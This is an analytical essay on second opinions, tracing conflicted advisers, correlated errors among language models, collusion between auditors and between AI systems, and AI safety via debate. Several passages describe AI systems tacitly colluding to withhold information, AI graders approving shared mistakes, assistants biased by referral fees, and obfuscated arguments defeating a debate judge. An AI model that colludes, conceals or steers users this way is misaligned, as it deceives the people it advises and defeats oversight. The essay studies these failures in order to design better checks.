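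| Second opinion on offer | First adviser's average overstatement | People who bought it | People who estimated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and cheap | 70 dots | 79% | 80% |
| Good and expensive | 115 dots | 48% | 46% |
| Poor and cheap | 142 dots | 53% | 16% |
| Poor and expensive | 157 dots | 18% | 9% |

First advisers exaggerated much less when the other person could easily find out the truth. This counts against another explanation of the earlier results, that advisers exaggerate to make up for being discounted. If that were the reason, they should have exaggerated most when the second opinion was good and cheap, because people were then most likely to discount their advice. This experiment had no group without a second opinion, so we can only judge whether a good, cheap one makes first advisers more honest than none at all by comparing the 70 dots here with the 112 and 120 of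 solo advisers in the earlier experiments.

In the fourth experiment, a second adviser again increased the average overstatement, from 46 dots to 70, when there was only one round of advice. When the first adviser expected that there might be more rounds and that the other person could replace him, the second adviser made no significant difference (37 dots without one and 31 with one). The first adviser didn't know the exact number of dots in this experiment, so some of the bias may have been unconscious.

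The patient might therefore benefit from telling the clinic that a competent surgeon will check its advice, but not from mentioning a weaker check. It is less clear that telling her AI assistant would have the same effect, because the advisers in these experiments were people, and part of what changed was how they justified themselves. The effect of future business probably applies more readily to AI assistants, because the assistant's maker also loses if she finds out and cancels her subscription.

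### When the adviser also sells the treatment

A surgeon who recommends an operation often performs it too. Economists call services like this *credence goods*. The seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and the buyer may never learn whether the service was necessary. *Overtreatment* means selling the buyer a more expensive treatment than she needs.

*Health Services as Credence Goods* measured how often dentists recommend unnecessary treatment. The researchers sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists, and 28% recommended some. If he had picked two of those dentists at random and accepted treatment only when both recommended it, his risk of unnecessary treatment would have fallen from 28% to about 8%. This estimate assumes that dentists don't change their recommendations when they expect a second opinion. Under the same rule, more patients who need treatment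 would go without it.

In a laboratory experiment by Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016), *Second opinions in markets for expert services*, overtreatment fell significantly when customers could pay to consult a second expert. Lowering the price of a second opinion led customers to seek significantly more of them but did not reduce overtreatment any further. The savings on treatment exceeded the extra spending on second opinions when the price was low, but not when it was high.

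These experts became more honest when their customers could pay to consult someone else, while Sah and Loewenstein's advisers became less honest. The most likely explanation is that an expert who sells the treatment loses a sale when the customer goes elsewhere. The advisers in Sah and Loewenstein's first two experiments could not lose customers. When their fourth experiment made that possible, the second adviser no longer had a harmful effect.

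Results from a real market are less encouraging. *On the value of second opinions* (Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2020) describes a field experiment with computer repair shops. Telling the shop another expert's opinion neither increased the rate of successful repairs nor lowered the average price. A shop that knows the other opinion can adjust its own to match, much as a second adviser who has heard the first can match the first adviser's exaggeration.

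*Second Opinions and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Expert Markets* (Baumann and Rasch, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which experts can make honest mistakes as well as cheat. In the model, when the uncertainty is about identifying minor problems, the benefit of more accurate diagnosis may be offset by experts fraudulently recommending major treatment more often. Honest mistakes also make disagreements harder to interpret. If one surgeon recommends an operation and another doesn't, the patient can't tell whether the first is dishonest or one of them is mistaken.

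### Second opinions on advice from AI

A person using an AI adviser can err by following wrong advice (*over-reliance*) or by rejecting correct advice (*under-reliance*). Ideally, a second opinion should reduce over-reliance without increasing under-reliance.

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested this in three experiments. Each participant judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with recommendations from an AI model that was correct on 15 of the 20. The researchers chose a model that made plenty of mistakes so that they could observe both kinds of error.

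In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw another person's judgement of every review. They followed the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When the second opinions came from people who usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so participants had more chances to reject good advice than bad, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. On those figures, showing a second opinion every time would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about two-thirds of the time.

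The low accuracy of the second opinions probably limited how much they could help. Lu and colleagues chose three groups of people by how often they agreed with the AI. The reported agreement rates imply that these groups were right about 72%, 52% and 42% of the time, so none was as accurate as the AI and one did worse than chance. As in the example with two 80% advisers, a participant who saw a disagreement had little basis for choosing between the answers unless her own reading of the review helped.

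Participants relied on the AI less when the second opinion disagreed with it, regardless of which was right, but they didn't rely on it more when the two agreed. Lu and colleagues suggest that people may have used the amount of disagreement as a rough measure of the AI's quality, without thinking much harder about each review. They warn that someone could exploit this by supplying hostile second opinions to turn people against a trustworthy AI.

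Some of the 516 people in the second experiment were told that the second opinions came from another AI model, which made no significant difference. But these opinions were the same human judgements with a new label, so the experiment tested how people respond to the label, not how useful a second AI would be. Accuracy was significantly lower in two of the four groups that received second opinions than in the group that received none.

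The third experiment had 336 participants, and people in two of its three groups could click a button to request a second opinion. A little over a third of them ever did. They asked slightly more often when the AI was wrong, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Under-reliance still increased across everyone who had the button, and over-reliance did not fall significantly.

The results were better for 31 people who asked for a second opinion at least once and usually got one that agreed with the AI. Lu and colleagues matched them with similar people who had no button. Those who asked followed wrong advice 47% of the time, compared with 61% for their matches, and showed no significant increase in under-reliance. Their accuracy was not significantly different (73% versus 69%). This analysis was exploratory, and people who choose to ask may be more careful in ways that the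 matching didn't capture. For 44 people whose second opinions usually disagreed with the AI, asking reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) recruited 348 people and used several AI advisers at once. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again. Each participant made 50 predictions on one of these subjects. They answered first on their own, then saw the advice and could change their answers. Every adviser was a simple statistical model that was right in exactly 70% of cases, and a language model wrote the explanations that came with the advice.

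Tsuchiya and Baba tested the effect of the number of advisers by assigning 260 of the participants to one, three or five. Three advisers led to better predictions than one on two of the three subjects. Average accuracy rose from about 71% to 74% for income, and median accuracy rose from about 64% to 68% for dating. The difference for reoffending was not significant. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any subject.

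If the advisers' errors had been independent, the majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and the majority of five 84%. Participants improved much less than these figures would allow. The advisers had all learned from the same data, so they probably shared some errors, but participants also had trouble using the advice when the panel was closely divided. With five advisers, participants became more accurate after a four-to-one split but not after a three-to-two split, which also made them less confident on two of the three subjects.

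Unanimous panels had a stronger and riskier effect. When participants' first answers about income were right and the majority of a three-adviser panel was wrong, they kept their answers 60% of the time if one adviser dissented, but only 21% if all three agreed. The pattern was similar for the other two topics. Unanimous panels were right more often than divided ones, so following them was usually sensible, but participants gave up too many correct answers to do so. Some wrote that repeated agreement made them feel they ought to go along.

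Tsuchiya and Baba tested the remaining 88 people with three advisers that had human faces, names and a conversational tone. These features did not significantly change the participants' accuracy or how much they relied on the advice. A patient who hears the same recommendation from three AI systems is therefore likely to find it hard to resist, even if they present it plainly. She can at least write down her own view before reading theirs, as these participants did, so that she will notice if she changes her mind only because they all agreed.

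## Shared errors and collusion between advisers

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein compares someone who checks his memory of a timetable against his own mental picture of it to a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that what it says is true. Both are consulting the same source again. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* quotes Wittgenstein's objection that "justification consists in appealing to something independent". If three AI assistants all recommend an operation to the patient with the damaged disc, she may have three independent opinions or the same opinion repeated three times.

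In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) applies a similar idea to people who follow a leader. If a follower would repeat his leader's view whether it was true or false, someone who has already heard the leader learns nothing from hearing the follower agree.

The value of a second adviser's agreement depends on how much more often he agrees when the first adviser is right than when the first is wrong. If a patient's first adviser is right 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 that his recommendation is correct. An adviser who always follows the first agrees every time, so his agreement leaves the odds at 4 to 1. If the second adviser instead agrees in 90% of the cases where the first is right and 60% of the cases where the first is wrong, his agreement raises the odds to 6 to 1, or about 86%. A second adviser can therefore be useful without being fully independent, as long as he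 is more likely to disagree when the first is wrong.

Two advisers may make the same mistake because of shared evidence, shared training, copying or collusion, and each needs a different remedy.

When two advisers rely on the same evidence, as when the patient's retired friend had only the assistant's summary to go on, the patient needs new evidence more than a new adviser. Shared training is harder to spot. Two surgeons who learned from the same teacher can examine separate scans and misread both in the same way, and so can two AI models trained on the same text. In that case, she needs an adviser who was trained differently.

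Copying occurs when the second adviser sees the first one's answer and moves towards it. The patient can prevent this by withholding the first answer until she has the second. In *collusion*, advisers who should check each other agree, explicitly or tacitly, to withhold information. Keeping their answers apart may not prevent this, because they can agree beforehand what to say. She has to change what they gain by staying silent, or make it harder for them to reach a deal.

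### How much a correlated adviser adds

*Error correlation*, written *ρ*, measures how far two advisers err on the same questions in the same direction. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If each adviser is wrong with probability *p*, the chance that both are wrong is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the chance that both advisers are wrong if their errors are unrelated, and the second is the extra chance from correlated errors. Dividing the sum by *p* gives *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*), the chance that the second adviser is wrong when the first is.

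If two advisers are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.77, both are wrong in about 16 cases out of 100, and the second repeats about 82% of the first one's errors. With independent errors, those figures would be 4 cases and 20%. When the correlated advisers agree, they are right about 82% of the time, barely more than the 80% for one adviser alone and less than the 94% for the two independent advisers in the earlier example. The patient also gets fewer warnings, because they disagree in only about 7 cases out of 100 instead of 32.

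A related formula applies when she averages several estimates. The *effective number of advisers* is the number of independent advisers whose average would be as accurate as that of the *n* she actually has:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

With a correlation of 0.77, three advisers are equivalent to about 1.2 independent advisers. However many she adds, the equivalent number never exceeds 1/*ρ*, or about 1.3. Averaging two surgeons' estimates of her recovery time would reduce the typical error from four weeks to only about 3.8, rather than to 2.8 as in the earlier example.

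The figure of 0.77 comes from a study of AI forecasts, whose errors vary in size, so applying it to yes-or-no answers is only an illustration. The study's way of measuring errors also probably raises the figure.

### Measured errors of AI models

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three models from different companies (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro) give probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, after the outcomes were known. Spiro defined an error as the model's probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

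Part of this correlation arises because the forecasters are predicting the same outcome. If two forecasters know nothing and each say roughly 50% to every question, both will be about 50 points too low when the event happens and about 50 points too high when it doesn't. Their errors will correlate almost perfectly even though they share no source. Spiro cites earlier research that typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if that research measured errors in the same way.

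Spiro also found signs of shared training. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes. Their average bias varied by topic much as the bias of Metaculus's human forecasters did before ChatGPT appeared, which suggests that the models had learned human biases from what people write. This comparison covered only five topics and was borderline statistically significant. If the models did learn these biases from people, a patient should not be much reassured when an assistant's advice matches their hunch, since both may come from the same articles.

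*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of the shared outcome by looking only at questions that two models both got wrong. It compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would pick the same one a third of the time. The models did so 60% of the time. For 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

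Some of this agreement would occur without shared training, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. But Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more than this would predict. So did more accurate models, even after controlling for company. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

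In the same study, one model graded the others and overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A second AI system that checks the patient's assistant would approve the same kind of error.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Two accurate models agree often because both are usually right, so the researchers used a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity,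 so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Companies have since replaced most of the models in these two studies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2, and older ones such as Llama 3.3 and Command R. They compared three ways of using the models' answers to 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law.

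| Way of using the 15 models | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 84.3% |
| Follow the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% |
| Somehow always pick a model that is right, if there is one | 98.4% |

The majority did worse than the best model partly because weaker models had equal votes, and the weakest was right only 58% of the time. Shared errors also lowered the majority's accuracy. If the errors had been independent, a majority of 15 models with these accuracies would have been right about 98% of the time. But when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model nearly always had the right answer, but a person who didn't know the law couldn't tell which one.

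A few of the shared errors occurred because the questions relied on information that none of the models had. Some of the hardest questions referred to a document the models had not received, or to a court ruling more recent than their training. Giving the models the document might fix these errors, but another model without it would probably fail too.

### Whether a different developer helps

A patient who wants a second AI opinion would naturally try another company's model. Asking the same model again achieves little. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured the errors of 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models.

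Other researchers have compared models from the same developer or family with models from different ones. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models on mathematics, science and general knowledge, and then on a harder set. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether the first sentence in a pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 configurations of AI judges to check labels for online shopping.

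| Study and task | Average correlation, same family | Average correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli, pairs of sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE*, product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Correlations are lower between models from different developers in every row, but usually not by much. The gap is widest in *SynthAVE*, perhaps because some judges in the same family differed only in their prompts. *Shared Item-Level Error* found no clear difference between families. Kohli's three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and the closest pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 everyday calculation problems and found correlations between 0.38 and 0.65.

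The formula for the effective number of advisers gives about 2.2 for Kohli's nine models and about 2.6 for *SynthAVE*'s 21 configurations. Kohli estimates that ten human judges would count as between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same kinds of question. His tests may favour human judges, though, because they treated the answer most of 100 people had given as correct.

Kohli's panel was unanimous on about a third of the items and was wrong on 9% of those. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants gave up many correct answers when a panel was unanimous, and Kohli's result suggests that people defer to such panels too much.

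The correlations between pairs of advisers aren't enough to work out how often the whole panel will be wrong at once. Suppose three advisers are each wrong half the time, and no two have correlated errors. All three could still be wrong together a quarter of the time, an eighth of the time or never. Chen proves that the same ambiguity exists for any panel of three or more. In a test of 67 models, all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted that they would all fail on only about 2.3%. The size of this gap is uncertain because there were so few shared failures, but someone who consulted all 67 models would still have had no right answer to choose on those 17 problems.

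Combining models from different developers can still improve accuracy if they are about equally good. Chen compared three answers from one strong model with one answer from each of three models of similar quality. The mixed group was right about 2.7 percentage points more often, averaged over 60 ways of dividing the data. When the models differed in quality, majority voting usually did worse than the best model in the group.

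Varying the method may help more than varying the developer, but the evidence is thin. Kohli varied the wording of his prompts, the order of the possible answers and the randomness of the models' replies, and the correlation hardly changed. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46. In a fact-checking experiment, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditor from another model family shared just as many errors with the original judge. Pairing a model that was reluctant to reach a verdict with a decisive one did reduce the overlap. Replacing a single judge with the arrangement that overlapped least with it produced a gain of 10 percentage points, compared with 3 for the arrangement that overlapped most. The experiment tested only six arrangements, so this pattern is only suggestive.

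These studies all compared AI models that read the same question. A surgeon who examines the patient's back and orders a new scan has different evidence, training and methods from the patient's AI assistant, so the surgeon's errors are likely to overlap less with the assistant's than a second AI system's would. None of these studies measured the size of that difference.

### The price of a supervisor's silence

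Advisers can also cover for each other on purpose. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) is the standard economic model of this. In it, a principal hires a supervisor to watch the agent who does the work. The supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence about the agent, which she can hide but can't forge, and the agent can pay her to hide it.

Suppose the patient hires a surgeon to review a clinic's advice, and the clinic would make £3,000 from an operation the patient doesn't need. The reviewer sometimes finds proof that the operation is unnecessary. If the patient pays a flat fee, the reviewer loses nothing by keeping quiet, so a small bribe from the clinic is enough to silence her. To prevent this, the patient must offer a reward for reporting that is worth more to the reviewer than the most the clinic would pay for her silence. If the clinic can easily pay the reviewer, the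 reward must be more than £3,000.

A bribe is rarely worth as much to the reviewer as it costs the clinic. The clinic may have to disguise its payment as a consultancy or a favour, so that £3,000 of its money is worth only £1,800 to the reviewer. The patient could then keep the reviewer honest with a reward slightly above £1,800. Rules against gifts and side jobs therefore save her money even if a clinic can get round them. She can also reduce what the clinic would lose from an honest review, for example by agreeing a price that leaves little profit on the operation, although she may then find fewer clinics willing to treat her.

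The reward works because the reviewer can't invent evidence. If she could, a payment of £3,000 for every damaging report would tempt her to write them about honest clinics. An AI reviewer that gives only an opinion, with no scan or document that someone else can check, is closer to a reviewer who can invent evidence than to Tirole's.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argue in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999) that dividing the supervisor's job can make collusion harder, because a supervisor who sees only part of the evidence has less to offer in a collusive deal.

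A simpler example than theirs shows why. Suppose there are two searches, each with an independent 50% chance of proving that the operation is unnecessary, and one proof is enough to stop it. If a single reviewer does both searches, she finds proof 75% of the time. The patient must pay her £3,000 each time to keep the clinic from buying her silence, or £2,250 on average. If two reviewers do one search each, the clinic gains less by silencing one of them, because the other will still find proof half the time. Silencing one is then worth only £1,500 to the clinic, so a reward of £1,500 is enough to prevent it. The two reviewers find an average of one proof per patient, so the patient pays £1,500 on average for the same protection.

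The saving depends on keeping the reviewers apart. If the clinic knows that the second reviewer found nothing, it will pay the first the full £3,000. If it can make a deal with both before they search, it will avoid exposure in 75% of cases, which is worth £2,250, and will have to buy one proof on average. Each reward must then be at least £2,250, so dividing the work saves the patient nothing. Han Fei's rule about keeping officials apart is worth £750 per patient in this example.

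### Collusion among AI systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argues that collusion among AI systems is not a natural result of intelligence and that the people who build and run the systems can make it hard. He disputes the worry of some writers on AI safety that very capable systems would collude against the people who use them to check one another. According to Drexler, people can use systems with different designs, training and information, give them competing tasks, and limit what they can communicate or remember. A plan to deceive the user would then require every system to join in, even though each could do well by reporting the truth. Adding more diverse systems makes such a plan more likely to fail.

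As with dividing supervision, competing advisers are a useful check only if the systems actually differ, and models from separate companies often make the same mistakes. Systems that reason alike might also withhold the same information without communicating, if each expects the others to do so. This kind of tacit collusion leaves no bribe or conversation to discover. Even if one system is honest, it helps only if the user can tell which one it is.

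Drexler concludes that collusion can be avoided. The reply doesn't refute that, but it puts the burden on whoever sets up the systems to keep them different and separate, even when sharing a model, a memory or a data feed would be cheaper. Measurements of shared errors don't settle the dispute, because models that answer exam questions alike may or may not pursue the same aims. The competition theorem for AI assistants doesn't settle it either, because it assumes that providers don't form coalitions.

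### Who chooses and pays the checker

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. The state required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the client, so next year's contract was, in Tirole's terms, a payment for silence.

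Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's environmental regulator to test a different system. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a two-year trial. Auditors for these plants did not depend on them for work:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
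- Technical staff went back to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and measured the pollution again.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine solids such as soot), when about 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to see the true figures.

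Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the difference persisted when the researchers compared reports by the same firm under each system. Because a firm had the same skills and instruments in both cases, the false readings resulted from the arrangement under which each auditor worked, not from honest error. A captured assistant's recommendation similarly depends on who pays the referral fee.

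The trial changed several rules together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Tirole's model suggests that the rules support each other. Random assignment and central payment take away the plant's power to reward silence, and re-measurement makes a false report risky. Without re-measurement, an auditor on a fixed fee might stay at his desk and make up the numbers, like the idle investigator in Dewatripont and Tirole's model. A plant could also still bribe the auditor directly.

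The patient's second opinion might look independent and still work like Gujarat's old system. Her assistant may suggest the second adviser, or the assistant's maker may run the marketplace where she finds one and take a share of the fee. Advisers who often contradict the assistant could then lose business, even if nobody asks them to agree. The maker might also offer a second AI system as a built-in check, but it would still choose and pay both, even if the second had a different brand name.

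The patient would be better off if an insurer or a patients' association kept a list of advisers, assigned her one at random and paid the adviser from a common fund. But that organisation would then choose who is on the list, and its own interests could affect the choice. An insurer that saves money on every cancelled operation has a reason to list sceptical surgeons. Re-checking is also harder in medicine than at a factory. A technician can return to a chimney and repeat a reading, and another radiologist can reread the patient's scan, but the patient will probably make this decision only once.

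## How a person can judge between advisers who know more

When two advisers disagree, the person they advise must decide which to believe. Suppose the patient with the damaged disc also consults an AI system from a second company. Her own assistant recommends surgery at the clinic that pays its maker, and the second system recommends six months of physiotherapy. She doesn't know enough to settle the matter herself, and she can't learn enough before she has to decide. Goldman calls this the novice/two-experts problem. Two surgeons who disagree are better placed, because each can test the other's claims against her own knowledge.

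Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to judge between two experts: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, assessments of the two experts (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He thinks this evidence can sometimes justify trusting one expert over the other, but he does not think a novice will always have enough of it.

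### Five kinds of evidence

An expert's argument mixes claims that a novice can check with claims that only an expert can check. Goldman calls the second kind *esoteric*. The patient can confirm that a trial exists and that its patients were about her age, but she can't tell whether her scan shows a disc pressing on a nerve, or how far to trust a trial that lost a third of its patients. Since most of the important claims are esoteric, it seems she can judge only which system argues better, and that system may be wrong.

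Goldman replies that the course of an argument can show who knows more, even to a listener who can't assess its content. Suppose the second system answers every point the assistant makes, while the assistant never answers the objection that its trials stopped after six months. The best explanation may be that the second system knows the subject better. Goldman calls this *dialectical superiority* and distinguishes it from debating skill. He admits it is not conclusive, and that quick, smooth replies are an even weaker sign, because a well-coached witness can give them.

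Whether an expert answers every point, and how quickly, is probably much weaker evidence when the experts are AI systems. A person who doesn't know the literature tends to run out of replies, but an AI system can immediately write a fluent reply to almost anything. The patient can still press both systems for claims she can check. If one of them cites a trial that doesn't exist, she learns something about its reliability without knowing any medicine.

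The larger group of other experts may carry less weight than the smaller one. Suppose the odds that a patient should have an operation start even, three AI systems recommend it, and two surgeons with separate scans advise against it. Each of the five is right 80% of the time. If the three AI systems always give the same answer, they count as one adviser, and their advice alone would put the odds at 4 to 1 for the operation. If the surgeons' errors are independent, their advice alone would put the odds at 16 to 1 against it. Together, the advice makes the odds 4 to 1 against the operation, so the patient should wait, although three of the five advisers recommend it.

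Coady's *When experts disagree* accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but disputes Goldman's principle that an adviser who merely follows another adds no weight by agreeing. The patient's conclusion holds even if such agreement adds some weight, as long as the three AI systems together count for less than two independent advisers.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since examiners certify people who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is its score on a medical test. A high score shows that the system knows a lot of medicine, but not what it will recommend when a fee is at stake. If another AI system graded the test, the grader may also have accepted wrong answers because it makes the same mistakes, a problem Kim and colleagues found.

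Goldman says that if only one of the two experts has a reason to mislead, a novice with no other evidence should trust the other. He cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may prefer to study their most promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Goldman considers an expert's interests one of the easier things for a novice to discover. They are harder for the patient to discover, because the referral fee appears only in a contract between the clinic and the assistant's maker.

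Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a prediction that only an expert could make. Few people can work out when an eclipse will darken a particular city, but everyone there on the day can see whether the prediction was right. The patient could likewise write down what each system predicts about things she will observe, such as how far she will be able to walk in a month.

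She would need a lot of predictions to tell which system is more accurate. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, there is nearly a one in five chance that the worse one will have done at least as well after ten predictions. The record might also cover the wrong questions. A referral fee gives the assistant's maker no reason to distort a forecast about walking, so the assistant could have a flawless record on those forecasts and still give biased advice about the clinic. The maker may also replace the model, and then the record would be for a system she no longer uses.

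### How people choose between AI advisers

People may choose advisers on different grounds. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people in the United States and Britain to compare three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for work. A questionnaire first measured what each person valued. One adviser recommended the option that the person's values seemed to favour and gave reasons based on those values. A second recommended the same option but gave reasons the person cared less about. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option.

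Participants chose which adviser they would consult on a similar decision. In 40% of cases, they chose the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite option. In 31%, they chose the one that matched them on both values and recommendation, and in 29%, the one that matched only the recommendation. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want alternatives grounded in what they care about.

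A simpler explanation is that people may have ignored the reasons and chosen an adviser that recommended the option they liked. Two advisers recommended the option that the questionnaire predicted, and they split 60% of the choices almost equally. Only one adviser recommended the other option, so anyone who preferred that option had just one adviser to choose. The figures would be the same if people had ignored the reasons and liked the other option 40% of the time. The study didn't include an adviser that recommended the other option for less congenial reasons, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

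Participants then considered using the same advisers for new tasks, without seeing what the advisers would say. They no longer preferred the adviser that had recommended the opposite option. They were also more reluctant to use any adviser when it would have more control. They refused all three in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about who could draft a message, and 38% of choices about who could act for them.

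These dilemmas had no correct answers, and participants learned nothing about the advisers' interests or track records, so the study can't show whether people choose well. But its materials show how easily an adviser can fit reasons to a person. Park and colleagues produced four replies to each dilemma, one for each pairing of an option with one of the two conflicting values, and independent readers could usually tell which value each reply appealed to. If the patient trusts whichever system reasons from her own values, her assistant can use those values to argue for either treatment.

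### Debate between two AI systems

Goldman's novice listens to experts who argue as they please. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes setting up the argument so that telling the truth is the best way to win. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses. The systems learn by playing this game against each other many times, as other programs have learned chess and Go.

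The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, a claim that Irving and colleagues say needs testing. In their example, one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the system recommending Alaska says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The other system replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single line of argument rather than hearing every consideration about both places, and each system has an incentive to choose the line where its opponent is weakest.

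Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers to show how a short debate can settle a question too large for the judge. A similar method works for a medical register. Suppose one system claims that 640 of the 1,024 patients in a register recovered without surgery, when the true number is 400. Its opponent challenges the figure, and the system must then say how many recovered in each half of the register. If the two numbers add up to 640, at least one of them is false, and the opponent points to it. The system must then split that half. After ten splits, the dispute concerns a single patient, so the judge only has to check the addition and read that patient's record.

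An honest system could use the same procedure to defend the figure of 400, and its opponent would have no winning reply. The method works only if the record can't be faked, which Irving and colleagues also treat as a condition of debate. If the assistant supplies the records, the patient is checking the assistant's claims against the assistant's own evidence.

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, gives a more general version of this result. Replace the human judge with a program *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If a system proposes an answer and *H* checks it, they can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. In a debate with two statements about a question *q*, the first system wins if

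∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, if it can make some statement *x* that still convinces the judge whatever reply *y* the opponent gives. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns can grow polynomially too, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE. This much larger class contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, because people are not programs and real AI systems don't play perfectly.

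"AI Safety via Debate" describes a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels, and two systems that knew the whole image took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. They couldn't fake a pixel. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

The patient might never see a debate. Irving and colleagues intend debate mainly as a way to train AI systems, and a trained system can give its answer without one. She would then have to trust that the maker had trained the system through debate and that the judges had been hard to fool.

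### Arguments too long to check

In the register example, the honest system can always tell which half contains the false number, but many arguments don't allow this. Suppose the assistant supports the operation with a chain of 1,000 estimates about nerves, scar tissue and the patient's age, and one of them is wrong. The second system may be sure that the conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake. If it has time to check 20 estimates at random, it has a 2% chance of finding the bad one. The judge could ask about almost any step and find it correct. A 2020 post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

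The original theory also required too much computation from the honest system. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), it assumed that this system could simulate another AI for an exponential number of steps. For a question of size 50, that could mean about a million billion steps (2 to the power of 50), where a polynomial method might need 2,500 (50 squared). The paper presents debates in which the honest system can always succeed in a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many.

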